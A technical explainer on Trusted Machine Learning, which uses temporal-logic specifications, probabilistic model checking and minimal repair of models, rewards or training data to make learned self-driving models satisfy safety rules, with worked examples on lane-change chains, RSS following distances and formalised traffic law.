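# Making learned driving models satisfy temporal-logic safety rules by repairing the model or its training data

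## Learned driving models, temporal logic and the origin of Trusted Machine Learning

Trusted Machine Learning (TML) is a method for making a learned model satisfy a rule about events in time. Researchers at SRI International and the University of Wisconsin–Madison have worked on it since 2016, with a self-driving car as their first example. They write the rule as a logical formula, called the specification, and use an algorithm to check whether the model satisfies it. If it doesn't, they make the smallest change they can to the model, its training data or its reward. The method combines machine learning with formal verification, which proves that a system has a stated property.

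### What a car learns, and what an average hides

A self-driving car can contain several learned parts. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of lanes and objects. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. Some developers train a separate network for each job, while others train one network to turn sensor signals directly into steering commands. The organisers of a 2017 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked for papers on perception, the prediction of traffic scenes and driving policies learned by trial and error. Trusted Machine Learning (TML) began with the planning decision of what to do about a slow vehicle ahead.

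Training usually minimises the average error over many recorded examples, and developers then report the average error on examples they held back. A low average error is weak evidence that the car never breaks a given rule. A network that makes ten decisions a second with 99.99 percent accuracy still makes 3.6 wrong decisions per hour of driving. The average error does not show whether those mistakes happen on an empty road or in front of a pedestrian, and it does not cover situations missing from the recordings.

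Another problem is that many driving rules concern a sequence of decisions, so making single decisions more accurate would not be enough to satisfy them. For example, a rule might require a car to do something about a slow truck ahead. Staying behind the truck for one more second does not break this rule, and no single second of a ten-minute crawl need count as an error, so only the whole sequence can show a violation.

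### Markov chains, decision processes, policies and rewards

Checking sequences requires a model that generates them, and the simplest in this field is the Markov chain. It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities between states, and a list of the labels that hold in each state. The probabilities out of any state add up to one and depend only on the current state.

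Here is a toy example. A car has come up behind a slow truck. In each second it changes lane with probability 0.3, slows down with probability 0.5, or carries on as before with probability 0.2. Once it has changed lane or slowed down, it stays that way. (The lane-change chain that the TML researchers published has seven states, with probabilities learned from simulated drives.)

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action, so the probabilities of the next state depend on both the current state and the action. In *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (2018), Ghosh, Jha and colleagues describe a car that has to overtake a van. Their MDP has eleven states, which represent positions in the right lane, positions in the left lane, and a failed manoeuvre. One of the right-lane positions is a collision with the van. The actions are to drive forward, move left and move right.

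A policy is the rule that picks the action, for instance "when directly behind the van, move left". Fixing a policy that depends only on the current state removes the choice of action, so the model becomes a Markov chain again and can be checked as one.

A reward function gives each state a number, and the best policy is the one that collects the most reward over time. In the overtaking example, the reward is a weighted sum of three features: which lane the car is in, how far it is from the nearest unsafe state, and whether it has reached its target. The researchers first inferred the weights from a demonstration that contained no collision, but with those weights, the best action for a car directly behind the van was to drive into it.

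### Rules about time

A temporal logic builds formulas from predicates, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "the car has changed lane", and from operators that specify when they are true. The table below lists the four main operators, and its last column gives the probability of each example in the toy chain.

| Operator | When it holds on a drive | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
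| X φ ("next") | φ is true one step later | X reducedSpeed | 0.5 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it | keepLane U reducedSpeed | 0.625 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later step; short for "true U φ" | F changedLane | 0.375 |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true at every step; short for "not F not φ" | G keepLane | 0.625 |

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, puts a probability bound around such a formula. The standard example in the TML papers is

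Pr>0.99 [ F (changedLane or reducedSpeed) ]

and it is true in a state if a drive that starts there reaches a lane change or a lower speed with probability above 0.99. "Until" and "eventually" can also carry a limit on the number of steps. In the toy chain the car has done one or the other within two seconds with probability 0.96, and within three seconds with probability 0.992. So the chain satisfies the rule with a three-second limit and breaks it with a two-second limit.

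Linear temporal logic is older, proposed by Amir Pnueli for computer programs in 1977. It has the same four operators but no probabilities, so a formula is either true or false of one complete run. That suits a rule for which nobody wants to name an acceptable failure rate, but it is less suited to a probabilistic model. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), a paper on learning from expert demonstrations under a safety rule, uses PCTL for that reason.

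Signal temporal logic (STL), from a 2004 paper by Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković, uses real time instead of discrete steps and applies to measured quantities. An example of an STL rule is "For the next ten seconds the gap to the car ahead stays above two metres." STL also yields a number called the robustness. If the gap shrinks to a minimum of 1.5 metres, the drive breaks the rule by half a metre and has a robustness of −0.5.

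### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide rules about time into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a drive violates it, a recording up to the moment of violation is proof. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite recording can prove a violation, because the good thing may still happen later. Ghosh, Jha and colleagues give an example of each: a robot arm should not come within five metres of a human operator, and a car should eventually get across a four-way intersection.

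Their main driving example, the rule about changing lane or slowing down, is a liveness property, because its formula uses the operator "eventually" and the events in it are good ones. Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues call it a safety property in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, the first paper on TML, and the 2018 paper repeats the label. SRI International's patent on the method, *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, correctly calls it a liveness property.

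The formula sets no deadline. If the car in the toy chain carries on as before with probability 0.999 in each second, it follows the truck for 1,000 seconds on average, close to seventeen minutes, before it changes lane or slows down. It still satisfies the formula with probability one. A car that changes lane into the side of another car also satisfies it, because no predicate in the formula concerns a collision. The researchers note that a real controller would use a version with a time limit. A version such as "change lane or slow down within three seconds" would also be a safety property in the technical sense, since three seconds of recording are enough to show a violation.

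*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* uses a PCTL rule that is about safety from the start. One of its experiments uses the mountain car, a standard toy problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The rule sets a speed limit near both edges of the track, and the PCTL formula caps the probability of breaking that limit within a set number of steps. None of the 2,000 expert demonstrations broke the limit, but a policy learned from them without the rule broke it with probability 69.2 percent and needed 54 steps on average to reach the top. With the cap at 30 percent, the learned policy broke the limit with probability 18.9 percent and needed 64 steps. With the cap at 20 percent, the probability fell to 4.9 percent, but the car never reached the top within the 66 steps allowed.

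The safest policy stayed at the bottom of the valley, where its probability of breaking the speed limit was zero. A car that never moves satisfies many safety rules, so a usable specification also needs a liveness requirement, such as eventually reaching a goal. It also helps to know whether a proved rule is a safety rule or a liveness rule.

### Model checking and counterexamples

Testing samples some drives. Model checking is a calculation over every drive that the model allows, including endless ones. For the toy chain one can do it by hand. Let x be the probability that the car eventually slows down. It does so at once with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.2 it is back where it began, so

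x = 0.5 + 0.2x

which gives x = 0.625. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and a program solves them together. The TML researchers used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The answer is exact for the model, up to rounding. Whether the model resembles the car is a question for whoever built it.

When the model breaks the rule, the checker can return a counterexample, which is evidence of the violation. If the rule has no probabilities, one path through the model that ends in a violation is enough, but a rule with probabilities often requires several paths. Suppose an engineer wants the car behind the truck to slow down with probability at most 0.6, perhaps because traffic behind it may run into it. The chain breaks this rule because the actual probability is 0.625. The most likely path, slowing down at once, has a probability of only 0.5. Waiting one second first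 adds 0.1, and waiting two seconds adds 0.02, so all three paths are needed to exceed the bound, with a total of 0.62. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) therefore defines a counterexample as a smallest possible part of the model that contains the violating behaviour.

### From model repair to Trusted Machine Learning

A counterexample helps an engineer find the fault, but for a long time engineers had to fix the model by hand. In *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011) set out to automate that step. They start with a model that fails a formula and look for one that satisfies it, changing only the probabilities that the designer has marked as controllable and keeping the total change as small as possible.

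One of their examples simulates a die by tossing a coin. With a fair coin, each face has probability 1/6. They require the probability of a one to be at most 1/8, and repair the model by calculating how far to bias the coin at each toss. They also applied the method to internet protocols, including a model of a well-known attack on the system that translates web addresses.

Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker version of the problem already existed for models without probabilities. Two years later, in *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Hahn and colleagues (2013) developed approximate methods for MDPs and built them into PRISM. All of this work takes the model as given and does not consider where its probabilities came from.

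A learned model's parameters come from data, so TML also draws on what Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist at Wisconsin, calls machine teaching. Machine teaching reverses ordinary learning by starting with the desired model and looking for the training data that would lead a given learning algorithm to it with the least effort. In 2015 Shike Mei and Zhu used this approach to work out how an attacker could best corrupt a training set. The TML researchers used the same formulation to find the smallest change to the data that makes the retrained model satisfy a rule.

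Shalini Ghosh, Patrick Lincoln and Ashish Tiwari of SRI wrote the first TML paper with Zhu. It covers Markov chains, PCTL and two kinds of repair, and its only case study is the lane-change chain. The manuscript is undated and marked as under review for ICML. The firmest early date is 21 June 2016, the date of the provisional application from which the patent claims priority. The same four presented a further version, *Trusted Machine Learning: Model Repair and Data Repair for Probabilistic Models* (2017), at a workshop of AAAI, another large conference on artificial intelligence.

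Susmit Jha joined them for the 2018 paper, which appeared in the workshop volume of a conference on dependable computer systems. It extends the method to MDPs and adds reward repair. Ghosh, Lincoln and Ramamurthy (2017) had already listed reward repair in their patent application, *Systems and Methods for Machine Learning Using a Trusted Model*, published on 21 December 2017.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote in the first paper that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet built temporal-logic constraints into machine-learning models. They cite close related work by one group that had checked PCTL rules on models of how people drive, and by another that had worked on MDPs with uncertain probabilities. The more distinctive contribution is probably the method for going from a failed check back to the training data.

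### The procedure

The three repairs share one form. Among the changes that the user permits, find the cheapest one after which the model satisfies the specification. Model Repair changes transition probabilities, Reward Repair changes the reward function, and Data Repair changes the training set and then retrains. In the 2018 version, Ghosh and colleagues put them in this order:

1. Learn a model from the data and ignore the rule for now. For transition probabilities this means choosing the values that make the recorded drives most likely. For a reward it means inferring one that would explain the recorded behaviour.
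2. Check the model against the specification. If it passes, release it unchanged.
3. If it fails, apply Model Repair or Reward Repair, depending on whether the probabilities or the reward are open to change. If the repaired model satisfies the rule, release it.
4. If no permitted repair of that kind works, apply Data Repair, learn the model again from the altered data, and check the new model.
5. If that model fails as well, report that these repairs cannot make the learned model satisfy the rule.

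Ghosh and colleagues require the changes to be small because an unrestricted repair could erase what the model learned about driving from the data. They also decided against merging the model and the formula into one larger model, a known alternative, because the number of states can then grow exponentially.

If step 5 reports failure, the search found no solution among the changes the user allowed, but a safe controller may still exist outside them. The search can also miss a solution within the allowed changes. Bartocci and colleagues point out that the optimisers search locally, so after a failed search the analyst must either restart from another point or prove that no solution exists.

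SRI's patent extends the procedure so that the system may try larger changes if small ones fail. If nothing works, it sends a notice that the model is not trusted, and the user can then change the rule and try again. Changing the rule is reasonable if it was badly written, but "trusted" then means only that the model satisfies the final version of the rule.

In the patent, SRI gives several reasons for repairing the controller before the car drives instead of using a wrapper, a second program that watches the controller and corrects it on the road. A wrapper generally takes a lot of computation to run, can introduce delays, and may force wider safety margins than the situation needs. Some controllers are also so complex that nobody can find useful bounds for a wrapper to enforce. Repair moves the work to the design stage, but its guarantee is about the model, whereas a wrapper reacts to the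 car's actual situation.

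## Writing a driving requirement as a formula

Model checking and repair take the specification as given, so any mistake in the formula ends up in the repaired model. The following-distance rule in the German road traffic regulation (StVO) shows how much an engineer must decide before writing a formula. In translation, the rule requires drivers to keep a distance that is "generally" large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. To formalize it, the engineer has to choose predicates, a logic, a time bound, the exceptions, and perhaps a probability threshold, and decide which rule takes priority when this one conflicts with another.

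### Predicates

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned nine German motorway rules into formulas in four steps. They collected the relevant law, including court decisions, restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, defined predicates, and combined the predicates into a formula. Lawyers can check the ordinary-language version, but the last two steps are harder for them to follow.

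The distance rule uses predicates for whether two cars are in the same lane, whether one is in front of the other, whether one has just cut in, and whether the gap is safe. Each is defined in terms of measured quantities. For example, a car is in front of another if its rear bumper is further along the lane than the other car's front bumper.

The lane-change example from the first TML paper uses much coarser predicates, such as "the car has reduced its speed". Coarse predicates keep the model small and the formula short, but this one is true whether the car slows by 1 km/h or stops. Measured predicates remove that ambiguity, but each needs a defensible threshold and a sensor that can supply the value, which is harder to obtain from camera images.

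Some legal terms cannot be fully defined. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), researchers split the distance sentence into six terms and asked legal experts to define them. The experts could define "large enough" only in part, because it depends on the stopping distance, which varies with road surface, tyres, weather and temperature. "Generally" allows exceptions for convoys and for pulling away after a wait in traffic, so the researchers apply the rule only if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. A monitor built this way reports only clear violations and misses those at lower speeds.

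### A safe gap in numbers

The best-known definition of a safe gap comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They imagine the worst case that a careful driver should allow for. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up during its response time and then brakes, perhaps less hard. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

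d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this number is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear and front car | 20 m/s each |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards | 4 m/s² |
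| B | hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, 10.25 m here. By then it is moving at 21 m/s and needs another 55.125 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

The result depends heavily on the two braking values. If the rear car can count on braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to 12.8 m. If B is infinite, meaning the front car could stop instantly, the gap grows to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an infinite B would make normal traffic impossible, while too small a B would leave real emergencies outside the model. They want regulators to set these values because they determine what one driver may assume about another.

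RSS restricts what the rear car does once the gap falls below d, so a gap below d is not in itself a breach. During the response time the rear car may accelerate by at most a, and after that it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The gap must fall to d before any collision, and from that moment a car that responds correctly has just enough room to stop. The argument then repeats from the next moment the gap is safe.

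*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a version of this result that is machine-checked in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Both proofs assume that the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

RSS has a weaker claim to represent the law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, but Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that it has no legal basis because it does not derive from any national law. A car that satisfies RSS could still break the StVO, so a developer who needs the car to satisfy both has to write formulas for both.

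### Which logic

Any of four logics can express the distance rule. Metric temporal logic (MTL), the only one not yet introduced, is linear temporal logic with time intervals attached to its operators.

| Logic | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | simple, with many tools | no direct way to state a duration |
| MTL | states durations, such as "for three seconds" | predicates are only true or false |
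| STL | also takes measured quantities and says by how much a drive passes or fails | for a detailed car model, engineers can usually only search for violations |
| PCTL | states probabilities, and an algorithm can settle it for a finite Markov chain | distances and speeds have to become a finite set of states |

*TR2MTL* (2024) rejects linear temporal logic for traffic rules because the logic has no notation for durations. This objection is weaker for a model with fixed time steps. At ten steps a second, "for three seconds" becomes a condition on thirty consecutive steps, which is clumsy but possible. *SanDRA* (2025) mentions software that does such conversions.

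PCTL is the natural choice for the Markov chains in TML. An engineer would compute the required gap outside the logic, label the states in which the gap is too short, and bound the probability of reaching such a state. The label does not record how far short the gap is.

### Robustness

STL keeps that information. In STL a predicate has the form "this quantity is above zero", and its robustness at any moment is the quantity itself. For the simplest version of the distance rule, "the gap is always at least d", the quantity is the gap minus d. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, give the standard rules for building up the robustness of a longer formula:

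- "not φ" has the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- "φ or ψ" takes the larger of the two values, and "φ and ψ" the smaller.
- "Always φ" takes the smallest value of φ over the time interval, and "eventually φ" the largest.
- "φ until ψ" considers each moment at which ψ might come true, takes the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value up to then, and keeps the best result.

Suppose a recording has three moments at which both cars are doing 20 m/s, with gaps of 45, 42 and 39 m. Subtracting the required gap of 40.375 m gives 4.625, 1.625 and −1.375 m. The robustness of "always" is the smallest of these values, about −1.4 m. It is negative, so the drive breaks the rule, and in the worst case the rear car would have been 1.4 m short of the room it needed.

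The number has two weaknesses. First, it comes from the worst moment alone, so a car that is too close for one second gets the same −1.4 as a car that is too close for a minute. Second, when a formula joins a distance rule and a speed rule with "and", the number is the smaller of the two rules' values, and switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour can change which rule that value comes from. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first weakness with a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

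Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, wrote the full RSS response rule for motorway driving in STL. They use the "release" operator, which requires one condition to stay true up to the moment when another becomes true. Once the gap becomes unsafe, and until the situation is safe again, the car must keep to the acceleration limit during the response time and then brake. If the gap drops to 39 m and the car brakes properly, it violates the simple "always" formula but satisfies this one.

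An optimiser then varied the simulated traffic to push the robustness as low as possible. A simulation with robustness below zero is a counterexample. Finding none does not prove that the system satisfies the STL formula, because no algorithm can decide this in general for systems of this kind.

### Time bounds and probability thresholds

A time bound can decide whether a model passes, as it did for the toy lane-change chain, and its length also affects how the car drives. Maierhofer and colleagues give a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in.

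In the RSS gap example, if the new car in front holds 20 m/s and cuts in 30 m ahead, the car behind can restore a safe gap in about 1.6 seconds by braking gently at 1 m/s². If the new car cuts in 15 m ahead, the same braking takes about 3.6 seconds and misses the three-second deadline, but braking at 2 m/s² takes about two seconds. A three-second bound therefore requires firmer braking after a close cut-in, while a five-second bound would allow a smoother ride but also more time at an unsafe distance.

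Zero tolerance suits rules about what the car controls, such as its own braking once the gap is short, but rules about events that also depend on other drivers or sensor errors are better stated with a probability.

A threshold needs a unit and a reason, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give both for fatal accidents. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which means a fatal accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They base the factor of a thousand on the record of airbags and on aviation standards. They also calculate that supporting such a claim by testing alone would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the testing would have to restart after every change to the planning software.

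The bound of 0.99 in the lane-change rule applies each time the car approaches a slow vehicle. At that bound, a car that meets ten slow vehicles an hour could fail about once every ten hours. That may be acceptable if failing means staying too long behind a truck, but it would be far too lenient for a rule about collisions.

### Exceptions

With its exception, the Munich group's distance rule reads roughly as follows:

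G [ (sameLane and inFront and not recentCutIn) → keepsSafeDistance ]

The arrow means "if … then", and "recentCutIn" is true for three seconds after the other car starts to cut in. Without this term, any driver could make the car behind break the rule by pulling in front of it. The rule against driving faster than traffic in the lanes to the left does not apply to queues, lanes separated by a broad marking, or cars on an access ramp.

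Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from a drone dataset of German motorways. They found that 62.9 percent of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, 77.9 percent obeyed the speed rule, and 36.6 percent obeyed every rule tested. A driving model trained on such recordings is likely to learn the violations too, which is the problem repair is meant to address.

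Formulas for intersections are longer, and their omissions are more serious. Maierhofer and colleagues cover stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has a clear view. A proof that a model satisfies these formulas would therefore not show that it behaves correctly around a cyclist.

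### When rules conflict

Suppose a broken-down car blocks a lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the next. The car behind can obey the rule to stay in its lane or the rule to make progress, but not both. If an engineer joins the two rules with "and", no drive satisfies the combined formula, and a repair procedure can only report failure.

One option is to write an exception for every such case. A lawyer can read each exception, but Halder and colleagues consider this approach cumbersome and often unworkable because the number of combinations grows too fast.

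Another approach is to give each rule a weight and minimise the weighted sum of the violations. This is easy to build into a planner, but the right weights vary from scene to scene. Suppose collision avoidance has weight 5 and lane keeping has weight 1. The planner will then choose a plan that violates collision avoidance by 1, for a weighted sum of 5, over a plan that violates lane keeping by 7, for a weighted sum of 7.

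Halder and colleagues rank the rules instead. The plan that violates the top rule less is preferred, and each lower rule matters only if the plans tie on every rule above it. In their version of the broken-down car example, a plan that hits something comes last regardless of its other merits. The plan that makes the most progress never returns to its lane, so it ranks below one that makes similar progress and does return.

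Most planners minimise a single number, so the ranking has to be converted into one. Halder and colleagues round each violation to a limited number of levels and place the results side by side, highest priority first. Their method uses binary digits, but the idea is the same in decimal. A plan with no collision violation and a lane violation of 7 becomes 07, and a plan with a collision violation of 1 and no lane violation becomes 10. The planner chooses the first plan because its number is smaller. Two violations of the top rule that round to the same level count as equal, and the choice then depends on a less important rule.

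A full ranking also requires the engineer to order rules that nobody has ordered before, such as those on speed limits and traffic flow. Rulebooks, an alternative framework, let some rules stay unranked, but the planner may then be left with several plans and no way to choose among them.

### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and language models can draft them. An engineer could also skip the formula and put the traffic rule in the prompt of a language model that chooses manoeuvres. *SanDRA*, which describes a system of that kind, advises against this because the model may read the rule in more than one way and its reasoning stays implicit. There the formulas go into a separate verification step. (Formulas can also serve as rewards in training, as in later work with rules from the Highway Code.)

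Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small model with four billion parameters to translate English and Chinese requirements into STL. The model works in steps and uses ordinary software for arithmetic, such as converting "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" into the 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second that the formulas need. The researchers count a translation as correct if the whole formula matches a reference, apart from harmless differences in order and rounding.

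A simpler version of the model got 81.4 percent right on an older benchmark whose requirements come from a fixed grammar, compared with 66.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model tested. The full model got 51 percent right in English and 47 percent in Chinese on the researchers' own benchmark, which has physical units and realistic signals from six engineering fields. Only 56 percent of its English formulas had the right structure of operators, so most of the errors in English were in the structure rather than the numbers.

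Exact matching marks a correct formula wrong if it is written in a different form. When people instead judged the meaning of 100 translations in each language, the trained model scored 53 percent in English and 51 percent in Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 26 to 53 percent in English and from 27 to 49 percent in Chinese. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the trained model scored 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53. Newer general models are now available and may do better, but at these rates nearly half the formulas will be wrong, so somebody still has to check every one.

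### How well people read formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about linear temporal logic, explains that this check matters because the tool applies a formula even if the user misunderstands it.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, measured how well people can check STL formulas. In each of 30 questions, 62 adults saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's moves. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would give 33 percent.

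Participants usually recognised a valid formula as valid, but when a formula allowed the blue team to lose, they missed it more often than they caught it, which is a dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a tree did not significantly improve the scores. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

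Halder and colleagues reply that in engineering practice experts write the formulas, or software derives them from data. The point is fair, since most of the study's participants were new to the subject and all were new to the task. But experts also have to check what they wrote, and overconfidence was clearest among the trained participants.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to a formula, or asking people to choose between several formulas. With the method in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user doesn't have to work with formulas at all. Their program keeps a list of candidate formulas, finds a sequence of events that satisfies one formula but violates another, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. For the distance rule, it might show a car that stays too close for two seconds after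 a cut-in, and use the answer to choose between the formula with the exception and the one without.

In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found the right one every time when it compared all the candidates, and after ten initial examples it needed 6.2 further questions on average. The user in these tests was simulated and never gave a wrong label. The method uses linear temporal logic over finite sequences, so it does not yet determine thresholds in metres.

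### Faults that show in the results

Some faults in a formula are easier to find by running it on recorded drives than by reading it. An "if … then" rule holds whenever its condition is false. For example, all the vehicles in the motorway recordings obeyed the rule about leaving an emergency lane free in slow traffic, because there was no slow traffic. A perfect score is therefore a reason to count how often the condition was true.

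The same effect can occur when the score is less than perfect. About 90 percent of vehicles at two recorded intersections obeyed the stop-sign rule, which requires a three-second standstill before the line, but most of them never passed a stop sign. Among those that did, at least about a fifth must have broken the rule, many by rolling through slowly.

When a formula has no time bound, whether a drive satisfies it depends on where the recording stops. A car that has not yet slowed down behind a truck fails "eventually slows down" if the recording ends now, but passes if the recording runs for another minute and the car slows down in that time. Checking the formula on the same drive cut at several points shows this dependence.

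Two formalisations of the same vague legal term can require very different distances. For two cars at 20 m/s, the RSS example above requires 40.4 m. Maierhofer and colleagues use a similar formula for "large enough", but they assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the car in front, which gives about 7 m. The 62.9 percent of drivers who kept a safe distance were judged by this shorter requirement.

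The table of those braking values describes them only as user-defined. An engineer can test whether such a threshold matters by changing it slightly and running the check again. If the car behind can brake at only 8 m/s² instead of 10, the required gap grows from 7 m to 12 m, and some drives that passed will fail. Nobody can say which verdict is right without a stated basis for either value.

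## Learning a model from driving traces and checking it

Once an engineer has a formula, they need a model to check it against. In TML, the model comes from recorded drives, called traces. A trace lists, in order, the states a car passed through, so the engineer must first define those states.

### From traces to probabilities

SRI's lane-change controller takes over when the car gets too close to a slower vehicle ahead. One trace might be "behind the vehicle, moving to the left lane, moved to the left lane". In another, the car starts to move left, then aborts the lane change and slows down.

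The engineer then estimates the probability of going from one state to another by counting how often the recorded cars did so and dividing by the total number of departures from the first state. For example, if 89 of 100 cars moving left completed the move, 10 slowed down in their old lane and one stayed there at its old speed, the three probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01.

These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning the values that make the recorded drives most probable. With unknown probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the logarithm of the probability of those 100 departures is

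89 ln p₁ + 10 ln p₂ + 1 ln p₃

plus a constant. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so 89/p₁, 10/p₂ and 1/p₃ must be equal. The three probabilities add up to one, so the common value is 100, and the result is the same as dividing the counts.

Counting transitions treats all departures from a state alike, however the car got there. This assumes that driving has the Markov property. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a Markov chain, built from a user study, of how much autonomy people want their car to have as a drive goes on. The researchers started with a simple chain to see how well it fitted, and left open the option of using a more complex model.

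A chain lets an engineer check rules that nobody had thought of during the drives, and it contains probabilities that a repair can change. An engineer with only one rule to check could skip the chain and count the drives that satisfied the rule.

### The lane-change chain

The chain below is reconstructed from Ghosh and colleagues' table of states in the first TML paper, a list of eight weighted traces in the patent, and a formula in both documents for the probability that the car ever slows down.

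| State | Meaning | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | behind the slow vehicle | S1 0.49, S2 0.49, S3 0.02 |
| S1 | moving to the left lane | S5 0.89, S4 0.10, S3 0.01 |
| S2 | moving to the right lane | S6 0.78, S4 0.20, S3 0.02 |
| S3 | same lane, same speed | S4 0.90, S3 0.10 |
| S4 | same lane, reduced speed | none |
| S5 | moved to the left lane | none |
| S6 | moved to the right lane | none |

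The predicate "reducedSpeed" is true in S4, and "changedLane" is true in S5 and S6.

The rows for S1, S2 and S3 come from the trace weights. For example, the traces that begin with S0 and S1 have weights of 87.22 if they end in S5, 9.8 if they end in S4 and 0.98 if they end in S3. Dividing each weight by their sum, 98, gives 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The patent prints the second weight as 98 instead of 9.8, most likely because a decimal point was lost. A weight of 98 doesn't fit the published formula, and it would make a car that starts to move left more likely to slow down than to complete the move.

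The chance of ever slowing down is easiest to calculate backwards. The equation used for the toy chain gives a car in S3 a probability of 0.9 / (1 − 0.1) = 1 of eventually slowing. SRI International explains in the patent that parametric model checkers use the same step. They remove a state, connect its neighbours directly, and divide by one minus the probability of staying in it.

A car in S1 slows directly with probability 0.10 or by way of S3 with probability 0.01, which makes 0.11. For S2 the sum is 0.22. From the start, the probability is therefore

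0.49 × 0.11 + 0.49 × 0.22 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.1817

which is the published value. This calculation also determines the first row of the table. The trace weights alone would split S0 in the ratio 98 : 98 : 2, and the result would be 0.173. If left and right are equally likely, only 0.49 for each gives 0.1817.

In the chain, the car slows down with probability 0.1817. This breaks both a rule that the probability should be above 0.8 and a rule that it should be below 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues use these two rules to demonstrate their repairs.

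Ghosh and colleagues found that the chain satisfies the main rule without repair. The rule requires that the car eventually change lane or slow down with probability above 0.99. The car can delay doing either only in state S3, and the probability of staying there n times in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The probability that the car eventually changes lane or slows down is therefore 1.

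It fails if the rule has a limit of two steps. After two steps, a car that has done neither must be in S3, and the probability of that is

0.49 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0167

so the car has changed lane or slowed down with probability 0.9833. One more step reduces the remainder to a tenth, so with a limit of three steps the probability is 0.9983 and the chain passes, as the toy chain did. A step here is a move between states, so somebody also has to decide how many seconds it lasts before the limit means anything on a road.

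### How many drives are enough

The trace weights are relative, so readers can't tell from them how many simulated drives SRI used. Without that number, they can't judge how precise the probability 0.9983 is.

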